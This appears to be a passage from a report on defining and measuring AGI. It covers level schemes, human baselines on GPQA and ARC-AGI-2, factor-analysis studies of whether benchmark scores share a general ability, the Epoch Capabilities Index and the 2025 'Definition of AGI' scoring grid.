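*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI," reviews nine earlier definitions and proposes a series of levels instead of a single threshold, following the car industry's levels for self-driving cars. Its grid grades a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The examples in the table are the paper's own, mostly from 2023.

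| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
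| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None yet |

From Level 2 upward, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Without this rule, the percentiles would mean little for specialized work. If 5 percent of adults could program, a system that wrote very poor programs could be at the 95th percentile of all adults and still be worse than every programmer.

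A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models "Emerging AGI." *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) repeats that rating for systems of about 2024. Neither rating is much evidence about the models of late 2026.

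Morris and colleagues called their placements approximate, and at least one seems to break their own rule of comparing systems with people who have the relevant skill. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but most people cannot draw well.

The grid also divides performance much more finely than generality, which has only two columns, "narrow" and "general." It gives no rule for choosing between them for a model that is excellent with text and images but cannot process sound.

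### Why the levels came without a test

Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark. They thought choosing the tasks was too complex for one team and needed people from many organizations and disciplines. But they described the kinds of task a benchmark should include, such as learning a new skill, knowing when to ask for help and working out what another person is thinking. They thought the ability to do physical tasks would make a system more general but should not be required.

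The DeepMind researchers also declined to set the share of tasks that a system must pass. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people are also better at some tasks than others and still count as generally intelligent. Testers would keep adding tasks to a "living benchmark," and anyone could show that a system had not reached a level by finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot. Eventually, the remaining failures would be too unusual to matter.

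A forecaster could not settle a question about "Competent AGI" with these definitions, because two careful judges could disagree about when the failures had become unusual enough. The levels are more useful for describing a model than for deciding when AGI has arrived. A developer could report that a model is Expert at translation and Emerging at counting objects, which is more informative than saying whether it is AGI.

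### Cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind released in March 2026, supplies much of the missing procedure. Its co-authors include Morris and Shane Legg. Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book in 2001, without knowing that Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

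Testers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an outside party should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults would then take the same tasks, and the testers would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The resulting profile might show that a system beats 97 percent of people at memory and 40 percent at attention.

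According to the framework, a system below the human median in even one faculty would not match the generality of human intelligence. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions. They considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The maximum depends on one person, and recruiting more people cannot lower it.

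These profiles are still hypothetical. The researchers found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and Google opened a public contest on the data-science site Kaggle to help fill them. The researchers did not name any profile as the point where AGI begins.

Under this framework, a definition based on text, vision and audio would test perception thoroughly but most other faculties only incidentally. The researchers allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, so lacking hearing would not automatically rule out a model. For text, they propose that an AGI should understand a passage at least as well as a person who reads it from a page, even though the model receives the words directly instead of recognizing letters by sight.

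The researchers would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than a model alone, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and users get them all together. But a system with web search might then pass a test of memory for historical events by looking them up. To partly address this, the researchers would give human participants the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the test then measures search rather than memory for both groups.

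### Experts and non-experts on GPQA

GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, a set of 448 science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 percent. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field scored 34 percent, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People with or pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after correcting for errors they identified afterward.

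GPQA Diamond, the 198-question version, keeps only questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. Because of this selection, those two experts would score 100 percent, so a useful expert baseline needed new people, such as the PhDs OpenAI recruited. OpenAI's model o1 scored 78 percent, about eight points more than those PhDs, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI cautioned in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that this did not make o1 more capable than a person with a PhD.

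The table compares three models' scores on GPQA Diamond with three human standards.

| Model | Score (percent) | Non-experts, 34 | Recruited experts, about 70 | Two experts per question, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, at the test's release | 39 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| o1, 2024 | 78 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 96.0 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The non-experts' 34 percent comes from the full set. They would almost certainly have scored lower on Diamond, because most of them missed each question in it, so GPT-4 still passes. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the 34 and 65 percent figures in its description of Diamond, which could lead a reader to set the non-expert bar too high and the expert bar too low.

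GPT-4 was therefore either better than humans or much worse, depending on which people it was compared with. Astra fails only the strictest standard, by about eight questions. This is weak evidence against Astra, since an expert can get a four-option question right by luck and some of the official answers may be wrong.

### The average person and the panel on ARC-AGI-2

The colored-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 require no specialist knowledge. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that they tested 407 people in a conference room, paying each person $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. How well people did had no clear relationship with their occupation, technical experience or mathematical background, so the choice between ordinary adults and professionals seems to matter little for this test.

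The counting method matters much more. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that its test-takers averaged 60 percent, but other figures from its human testing are higher.

| What the figure counts | Human score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Average test-taker, as the foundation reports it | 60 |
| All attempts, including puzzles that the foundation later dropped | 62 |
| Attempts on individual parts of the final puzzles | 66 |
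| Attempts on the final puzzles, grouped by puzzle | 75 |
| Final puzzles that at least two people solved | 100 |

A model that scored 70 percent would beat the first three figures and fall short of the last two. GPT-6 Astra's 95.0 percent is well above every average but below the panel's 100 percent. The panel gets credit for a puzzle if enough of its members solve it.

The averages may understate what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted an attempt whenever someone looked at a puzzle for more than five seconds, so skipping a hard puzzle after a brief look counted as a failure. Paying people for each solved puzzle may have encouraged some to skip hard ones, although most worked through the puzzles in order.

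The panel score overstates what a typical person can do. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, there is about a 62 percent chance that at least two will succeed. The puzzle then counts as solved by humans even though most people would fail it.

A larger panel also does better. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, gave each puzzle to about ten people recruited online, with three tries each. 98.8 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one person, and more than 90 percent by at least three. With 1,000 people per puzzle, the share solved by at least one would probably be even higher. *H-ARC* presents this result as evidence that human intelligence can in principle solve any of the puzzles. A panel is therefore suitable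 for checking that a test is possible, but not for measuring a typical person.

Models have met one human standard on ARC-AGI-1 while missing another. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the first score above the nominal human baseline. But two people who had tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent. The sets of puzzles were different, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of about ten points.

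### The best person in every field

Some definitions set the bar at the best humans. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one that requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Morris and colleagues would put such a system at Level 5 and call it artificial superintelligence. A forecaster using this bar would be predicting a much later event than one using the median adult.

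No human meets this standard. The best mathematician alive is very unlikely to also be the best translator, composer and diagnostician. A machine that came second to a different specialist in every field would fail too, even though it would have high-level ability in more fields than any person in history. Failing to meet the standard is therefore not evidence that a system is less general than a human.

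The same difficulty appears with ordinary experts. GPQA's expert score of 65 percent combines the results of people who each answered questions in their own field. If each subject supplied a third of the questions, a chemist who scored 65 percent in chemistry and 34 percent in both biology and physics would average 44 percent. A model that scored 50 percent overall would beat this chemist, and would also beat a physicist and a biologist who did equally well in their own fields and equally badly outside them, but it would fall short of the experts' combined 65 percent.

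Even Level 2, Competent AGI, requires more than any one person can do. A system at this level has to match the median nurse at the non-physical parts of nursing, the median accountant at accounting, the median translator at translating, and so on for most cognitive tasks. That is a reasonable standard for a system meant to do many people's jobs, but it is too strict for judging whether a system is as capable as a person.

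A fairer test of that claim would give the whole battery to the same people, as the 2026 framework proposes, and compare the system with each person's complete set of scores. Percentiles for separate faculties can mislead. A system at the median in each of ten faculties outperforms half the sample in each one, but it outperforms few people in all ten, because few people score below the median in every faculty.

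### How long the human gets

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed the "t-AGI" scale, which compares an AI with human experts who get a fixed time t for a task, starting with one second and one minute. A one-hour AGI would have to beat most experts at problem sets, short articles and most tasks in office jobs, such as giving a legal opinion. A one-day AGI would have to negotiate business deals and build new apps, and a one-month AGI would have to carry out plans such as founding a company. A one-year AGI would have to beat experts at almost everything, because people can usually divide longer projects into parts.

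Ngo chose experts because most people have almost no experience with most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or programming means little. Results on GPQA support this choice, since non-experts with half an hour and a search engine scored only nine percentage points above guessing. He doubted that the exact level of expertise would matter much, but that seems less likely to hold for a test such as GPQA, where experts disagree with the answer key about a third of the time.

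His scale also covers groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any n people who work together for time t, and Ngo thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year. People in these groups could divide the work and correct one another, whereas members of the ARC-AGI panels worked alone.

Applying the scale requires knowing how long people take, which is also uncertain. Chollet and colleagues report an average of 2.7 minutes to complete an ARC-AGI-2 task, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a later paper on the same series of tests, gives about five minutes. A three-minute limit per puzzle might cut off many people or hardly any, depending on which figure is right.

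### Weak human baselines

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, which Wei co-wrote, summarizes their faults: samples were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answered different sets of questions, and scores were reported without any statement of uncertainty. ImageNet's baseline, which relied on one practiced annotator, is an extreme case of a small sample. A human score of 90 percent on a sample of 100 questions could easily be off by six points in either direction, enough to reverse many claims that a model has outperformed people.

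Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly says developers should describe what resources the participants could use. If developers compare a model's average with something other than a human average, such as the best participant's score, they should justify the choice. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of reference.

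Human scores also depend on effort. Pilot studies for *ChatBench* (2025) compared people who were offered a bonus for correct answers with people who were not. The bonus group had higher average accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons, where chance alone would give 13 or 14. The improvement was small, and in most of the comparisons people had help from an AI model, so this is only modest evidence about people working alone. Still, a tester who pays nothing for correct answers may set the human baseline slightly too low and make a model look better than it is.

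*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) finds that many evaluations make claims about human-like AI without testing any people. When its researchers collected human answers to common benchmarks, people often disagreed with the official labels. A model that scores 100 percent on such a test matches the labels, which may differ from most people's answers. For subjective questions, such as whether an act is morally permissible, there may be no correct answer to match.

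### Whether "human" names anything

Majumdar's objection that people vary too much to set a standard applies when the standard is just "human" performance, but a definition can avoid the problem by specifying which people were tested. For example, "at least 60 percent on these puzzles, the average of 407 people tested between November 2024 and May 2025" is a fixed standard.

Majumdar also argues that people are not general in any formal sense. They have adapted to a narrow range of conditions and fail at tasks that are easy for a machine, such as multiplying very large numbers. Matching people would therefore not show that a machine is general.

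That argument is harder to answer. If the sample of people is stated, researchers can check whether a system matches those people on those tasks, but anyone who defines AGI this way has to assume that this is the kind of generality worth measuring.

Results from a sample can also be used to estimate how a larger population would perform. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tries to do this for the whole world population, using scores from existing tests such as the PISA exams for 15-year-olds. A language model receives a question, a description of the people who were tested on it and their success rate, and estimates how often people worldwide would succeed. The difficulty level is −log_B(p), where p is the estimated share who would succeed and B is a base that the researchers set separately for each ability. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer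 is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

This puts very different tests on one human scale. The researchers checked the method by using a subgroup's results to predict those of the full sample, and their best versions had low errors. But nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population on these questions, so extrapolating from the exam-takers to everyone else still depends on the language model's estimate. The method also covers only text, so for images and sound a forecaster would still have to recruit people, describe them and give them the test.

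## Studies of whether scores on different tests rise together

A definition of AGI based on text, vision and audio tests relies on breadth as evidence of generality. This inference is reasonable for people. Someone with a large vocabulary is also likely to be better than average at picturing how an object would look if turned around, although the two tasks have little in common. A psychologist can therefore use test scores to learn something about abilities the test left out. Studies have found that AI models mostly follow the same pattern on text tests, but the evidence for image tests is thin, and none of the studies described here reports results for audio tests.

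The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Spearman proposed that one general ability, g, explained this pattern. The evidence is the correlation between scores on different tests, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means that they show no such tendency. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, give an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 between different mental tests in people.

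### How factor analysis works

The table shows correlations between scores on four tests that Ilić and Gignac used on 591 language models. In the first, the model chooses the sentence that best continues a short everyday scene. The second is GSM8K, the set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The third covers algebra and statistics, and the fourth has questions about passages on American history.

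| | Everyday scenes | Arithmetic | Mathematics | US history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Arithmetic | 0.58 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between test scores. With a single factor, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with that factor. If the factor accounted for everything the tests share, the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their loadings.

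The loadings that best fit this table are about 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.93, in row order. The square of each loading is the share of the variance, or spread, in that test's scores that the factor explains. The four squares average about 0.72, so one factor explains roughly 72 percent of the variance.

The fit is not perfect, because the two reading tests correlate more strongly than one factor can explain, and so do the two mathematical ones. The loadings predict a correlation of 0.72 between everyday scenes and US history, but the actual figure is 0.82. For arithmetic and mathematics, they predict 0.70, and the actual figure is 0.80. An analyst could add a second factor to capture this, but would have to judge whether the better fit justifies the extra factor.

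Some of the studies use a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance, including variance specific to one test. Its percentages therefore tend to be higher. For these four tests, the first component captures about 78 percent of the variance.

### Language models on text tests

Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public battery of tests, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The average correlation between task scores was 0.56. They found three factors instead of one, which they interpreted as comprehension (33 percent of the variance), reasoning (17 percent) and "language modeling," or predicting the next piece of a text (31 percent). Training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning but worse language modeling, which would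 be surprising if a single ability drove both.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their three-factor solution, based on only 29 models, fit the data poorly by the usual standards. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced nearly the same three groups of tasks. But the factors were positively correlated, so the result doesn't rule out a broader factor underlying all three.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face, as of March 2024, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The average correlation between scores on 12 tests was 0.73, well above the average for people. One general factor explained 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people, and a smaller factor covered knowledge and reading.

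The factor was stronger partly because the tests were long. Half of them had 300 questions or more, and luck, which weakens correlations, affects long tests less. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The battery was also narrower than a human intelligence test, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac therefore called their result "artificial general ability" and left open whether the models had intelligence or only what they term achievement.

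In late 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, used newer and harder benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component captured about half of the variance and had a positive weight on every benchmark listed. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

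*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a dominant factor in the results of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that explained almost 70 percent of the variance in another collection of results, although up to three factors were larger than random data would produce.

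| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 language tasks | 33, 31 and 17, by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 language and mathematics tests | 66 |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About 50 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 standard benchmarks | 75 |
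| Krakauer | 19 | 5 language, mathematics and coding tests | 90 |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Burnell and colleagues used a method that spreads whatever the tests have in common over several factors, which makes each factor look smaller. The percentages also depend on the number of tests. With five completely unrelated tests, the first component would still account for at least 20 percent of the variance, but with 27 it could account for as little as 4 percent.

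Models can also perform poorly and still show a strong general factor. The 591 models answered about 49 percent of the questions correctly on average, and their scores would be just as closely correlated if every model had done half as well. Gignac argues that "general intelligence" should refer to this pattern of correlations, not to a level of ability. By that definition, AGI would already have existed among the models of early 2024 if the pattern had extended to spatial tests. Forecasting when AI will match people also requires a human score, which factor analysis does not provide.

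### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a single number can summarize each model fairly well. Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

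score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent and a model two units above it 88 percent.

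A computer program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Many sets of values would fit equally well, since adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of Winogrande at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts Winogrande scores of about 83 and 93 percent.

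The main advantage is that models do not all have to take the same tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. If two models have no test in common, other models that took tests from both sets can link them. Psychologists have long used similar formulas, known as item response theory, to estimate a person's ability and the difficulty of each question. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* gives the simplest version, with one ability value per person and one difficulty value per question.

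Epoch AI's description of the index explains that the published scores are rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and that each model needs at least four benchmark scores. The scale has no fixed maximum or human reference point. According to the forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the size of each step depends on modeling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Going from 130 to 140 may therefore not be the same improvement as going from 140 to 150, which matters more for measuring the speed of progress than for ranking models.

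Ho and colleagues built the index on the assumption that there is a single capability, so it can't prove that there is one. They say the assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. When they compared predicted with actual scores, the predictions accounted for about 81 percent of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. One of the exceptions was GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models did better on it than predicted, and several Claude models did worse.

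### Images and sound

The GeoBench result suggests that a model's general score is a less reliable guide to how well it handles images, which is a possible problem for a definition based on text, vision and audio. Epoch AI's second component also suggests this, since the "Claude-like" models were relatively weak on benchmarks that included a video test and a test of physical intuition from pictures. Both results are weak evidence because they come from a handful of benchmarks.

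*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) describes VisFactor, a set of image tests adapted from human cognitive testing. Models' VisFactor scores had a correlation of 0.81 with their scores on MMMU-Pro, the college exam with pictures, and 0.93 with their scores on a set of visual puzzles. All of these tests use images, so the result supports a common factor within vision but not one that connects vision to text.

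A high correlation between a text test and an image test could be misleading. A model that is good with text can gain points on a test such as MMMU without using the image, so the two scores would rise together partly because both tests measure reading. A better comparison would use questions that require seeing the image, such as those in HumanSightBench.

For audio, the studies do not give forecasters even this much. A correlation between text and audio scores would also exclude every model that cannot process sound, such as GPT-6 Astra, leaving only models whose developers had chosen to work on both text and audio.

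### Why scores can rise together without a shared ability

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 among scores on 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. But it cautions that correlations are higher when the models were built years apart, because newer models are better at almost everything. For example, if a company had separate programs for text, images and sound, and each improved by ten points a year for five years, the correlation between any two programs' scores would be 1, even if the programs shared nothing.

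Krakauer tried to remove the effect of progress over time. For 19 models that had taken the same five tests, he compared each score with the one expected for a model released on that date. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Progress over time therefore explains some, but not most, of the pattern in his small sample.

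He also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four tests, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. With so few models in the later group, one unusual model could have produced the drop.

Krakauer's evidence for specialization beyond the general factor is harder to accept. After removing the first component, he found that the remaining scores tended to move in opposite directions, with an average correlation of −0.24. However, the component weighted all five tests almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a higher score on one test has to be offset by lower scores on others. With five tests, this alone would produce an average correlation of around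 −0.25. His more specific finding that mathematics and science scores still rose together may be real.

Size is another reason scores rise together, because a larger network trained on more data usually does better at many tasks. In his master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. His statistical model, in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, fit the data better than ordinary factor analysis and had no dominant factor.

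Ilić and Gignac's results suggest that model size is only part of the explanation. The correlation between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters was 0.54, so size accounted for less than a third of the variance in those scores. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of what a developer put into a model, since it doesn't reflect the amount or quality of the training data.

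*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 entries from a public leaderboard and attributed about 40 percent of the variance in scores to model size. Explaining the answers still required a general factor and a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. The paper notes that many entries are modified copies of a few base models. Counting these copies as independent cases makes a result look much more certain than it is, which is why Ilić and Gignac discarded 85 percent of their sample.

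Developers also train on much the same web text and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. A company that wants to sell a general assistant has to improve the assistant's writing, coding and image recognition, and may use different data for each. Scores would then rise together because customers want all three. Similarly, a powerful engine doesn't improve a car's brakes, but cars with powerful engines tend to have good brakes because buyers of fast cars pay for both.

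The same question about causes remains open for people. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of g that doesn't require a general ability. If each test draws at random on 50 of 100 unrelated small skills, any two tests share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 0.5, close to the average correlation between tests in people. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a statistical summary, which almost everyone accepts, from g as a cause inside the mind, which is disputed.

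Even if g is a real cause of differences between people, it need not exist in a machine. Factor analysis describes how individuals differ but does not show how any one of them solves a problem. In people, g might reflect differences in how efficiently their brains work. Scores from a set of language models could show the same correlations for another reason, such as differences in their developers' budgets.

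### What would separate the two explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce about the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers pay for it.

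The best argument for the deep world is that models succeed at tasks nobody trained them to do. Large models trained only to predict the next word of web text beat specialized programs at many language tasks, which separate training for each task can't explain. Success with unfamiliar images and recordings would be even stronger evidence, because a program that had learned only narrow tricks with words should fail there. But this argument depends on the tasks being new to the model, which outsiders often can't check.

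The table gives three tests that could help decide between the explanations.

| Test | If there is one shared ability | If the skills are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Give models an unusual task that was not in their training data | Models with high general scores do better | General scores predict little |
| Train a model further on text alone | Its scores on images and sound rise too | Mainly its text scores rise |
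| Compare equally large models trained on different mixtures of data | They rank in about the same order on every test | The order changes from test to test |

The first test resembles a proposal by the psychologist Douglas Detterman. In 2011, IBM's Watson, a computer designed to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, beat two of the show's champions. Detterman suggested that experts on human intelligence should write a new battery of IQ tests for each trial. In the stricter version, the engineers could not add data or methods after seeing the battery. Ilić and Gignac think modern language models partly meet this condition, because developers are supposed to keep benchmark questions out of the training data. That seems generous, because benchmark questions often end up in training data anyway.

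Epoch AI proposes a similar test of whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general component. One difficulty is knowing what is unusual for a model. Another is that benchmarks get attention when leading models do badly on them, so the famous ones make models look less general than they are.

The second test would need a developer's cooperation. Its image tasks would also have to depend on seeing, as counting objects does, because otherwise a gain might come only from understanding the questions better.

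The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers are also paying for specialized training data for individual industries, which would be less necessary if improvements carried over easily between skills. But they might pay for this data even in a deep world if it also improved other skills.

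### Breadth of senses and breadth of abilities

Tests in text, vision and audio may all measure the same ability. For example, a system could name a country from a written description, a photograph of its flag or a recording of its anthem, and each time it would only have recalled a fact. A tester can also measure very different abilities using text alone, such as by asking a system to repeat a long list, work out the rules of an invented game and say which of its own answers are probably wrong.

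The studies of language models cover few of these abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the single factor it found partly to the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing, and introduces simpler tests of distinct abilities. Burnell and colleagues similarly note that the HELM tasks were supposed to measure many abilities but seem to measure only three. Adding image and audio versions of the same kinds of questions would make a battery cover more modalities but would not fix this problem.

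Learning is the clearest example of what a battery of text, vision and audio benchmarks can miss. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system might read, see and hear as well as a typical adult but be unable to learn a new card game from an hour of explanation and practice. It could still meet a definition of AGI based on these benchmarks, as long as none of them required learning. A blind person who learned the game in that hour, using braille cards, would not meet that definition, because they would fail the vision benchmarks.

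## The 2025 "Definition of AGI" and its score out of 100

A battery can include direct tests of learning. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors released in October 2025, gives a tenth of its points for remembering new information over days or weeks. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and the critic Gary Marcus. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and scores systems against that standard from 0 to 100 percent. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 27 percent and GPT-5 a score of 57 percent.

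The standard is one educated person, not the combined knowledge of all educated people, and it isn't economic. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI," for a system that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. They cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

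### Ten domains from a theory of human abilities

The framework adapts Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges mental abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as finding a path through a maze at the bottom. Psychologists developed it from more than a century of factor analysis of human test scores. By the 2000s, almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time were based on it, explicitly or implicitly. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, co-authored the paper.

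Hendrycks and colleagues merged some of the broad abilities and left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure mental rather than physical abilities. They ended up with ten domains, each worth 10 points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
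| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits a list of direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recite a limerick from two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
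| Visual processing | Pick the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say "hello" immediately after reading an instruction | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The battery is a list of tasks rather than a dataset. For each task, the paper describes the ability, gives a few examples and often names a benchmark with a pass mark. Passing the benchmark is usually necessary but not sufficient, since a model can do well on one set of questions without mastering the task. In a few cases passing is enough, such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, where a score above 95 percent earns both points for arithmetic if the model has not memorized the answers.

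This design keeps the abilities fixed and lets graders test them with the best tests available at the time, which avoids the choice between freezing a list of benchmarks and updating it. But someone then has to decide whether a new test fairly measures the old ability.

### How a model earns points for seeing and hearing

The appendices divide vision and hearing into nine smaller abilities.

| Ability | Points | What earns them | GPT-5 |
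|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 4 | Recognizing images, captioning images and clips, and noticing anomalies in both | 2 |
| Visual generation | 3 | Making simple images, complicated images and short videos | 2 |
| Visual reasoning | 2 | Rotating and folding shapes, reading charts and clocks, and planning movements | 0 |
| Spatial scanning | 1 | Tracing mazes, counting people in a picture and finding Waldo | 0 |
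| Speech recognition | 4 | Transcribing clean and noisy recordings as accurately as people | 4 |
| Voice | 3 | Speaking naturally and conversing without long delays | 2 |
| Phonetic coding | 1 | Working with speech sounds, such as deciding whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 |
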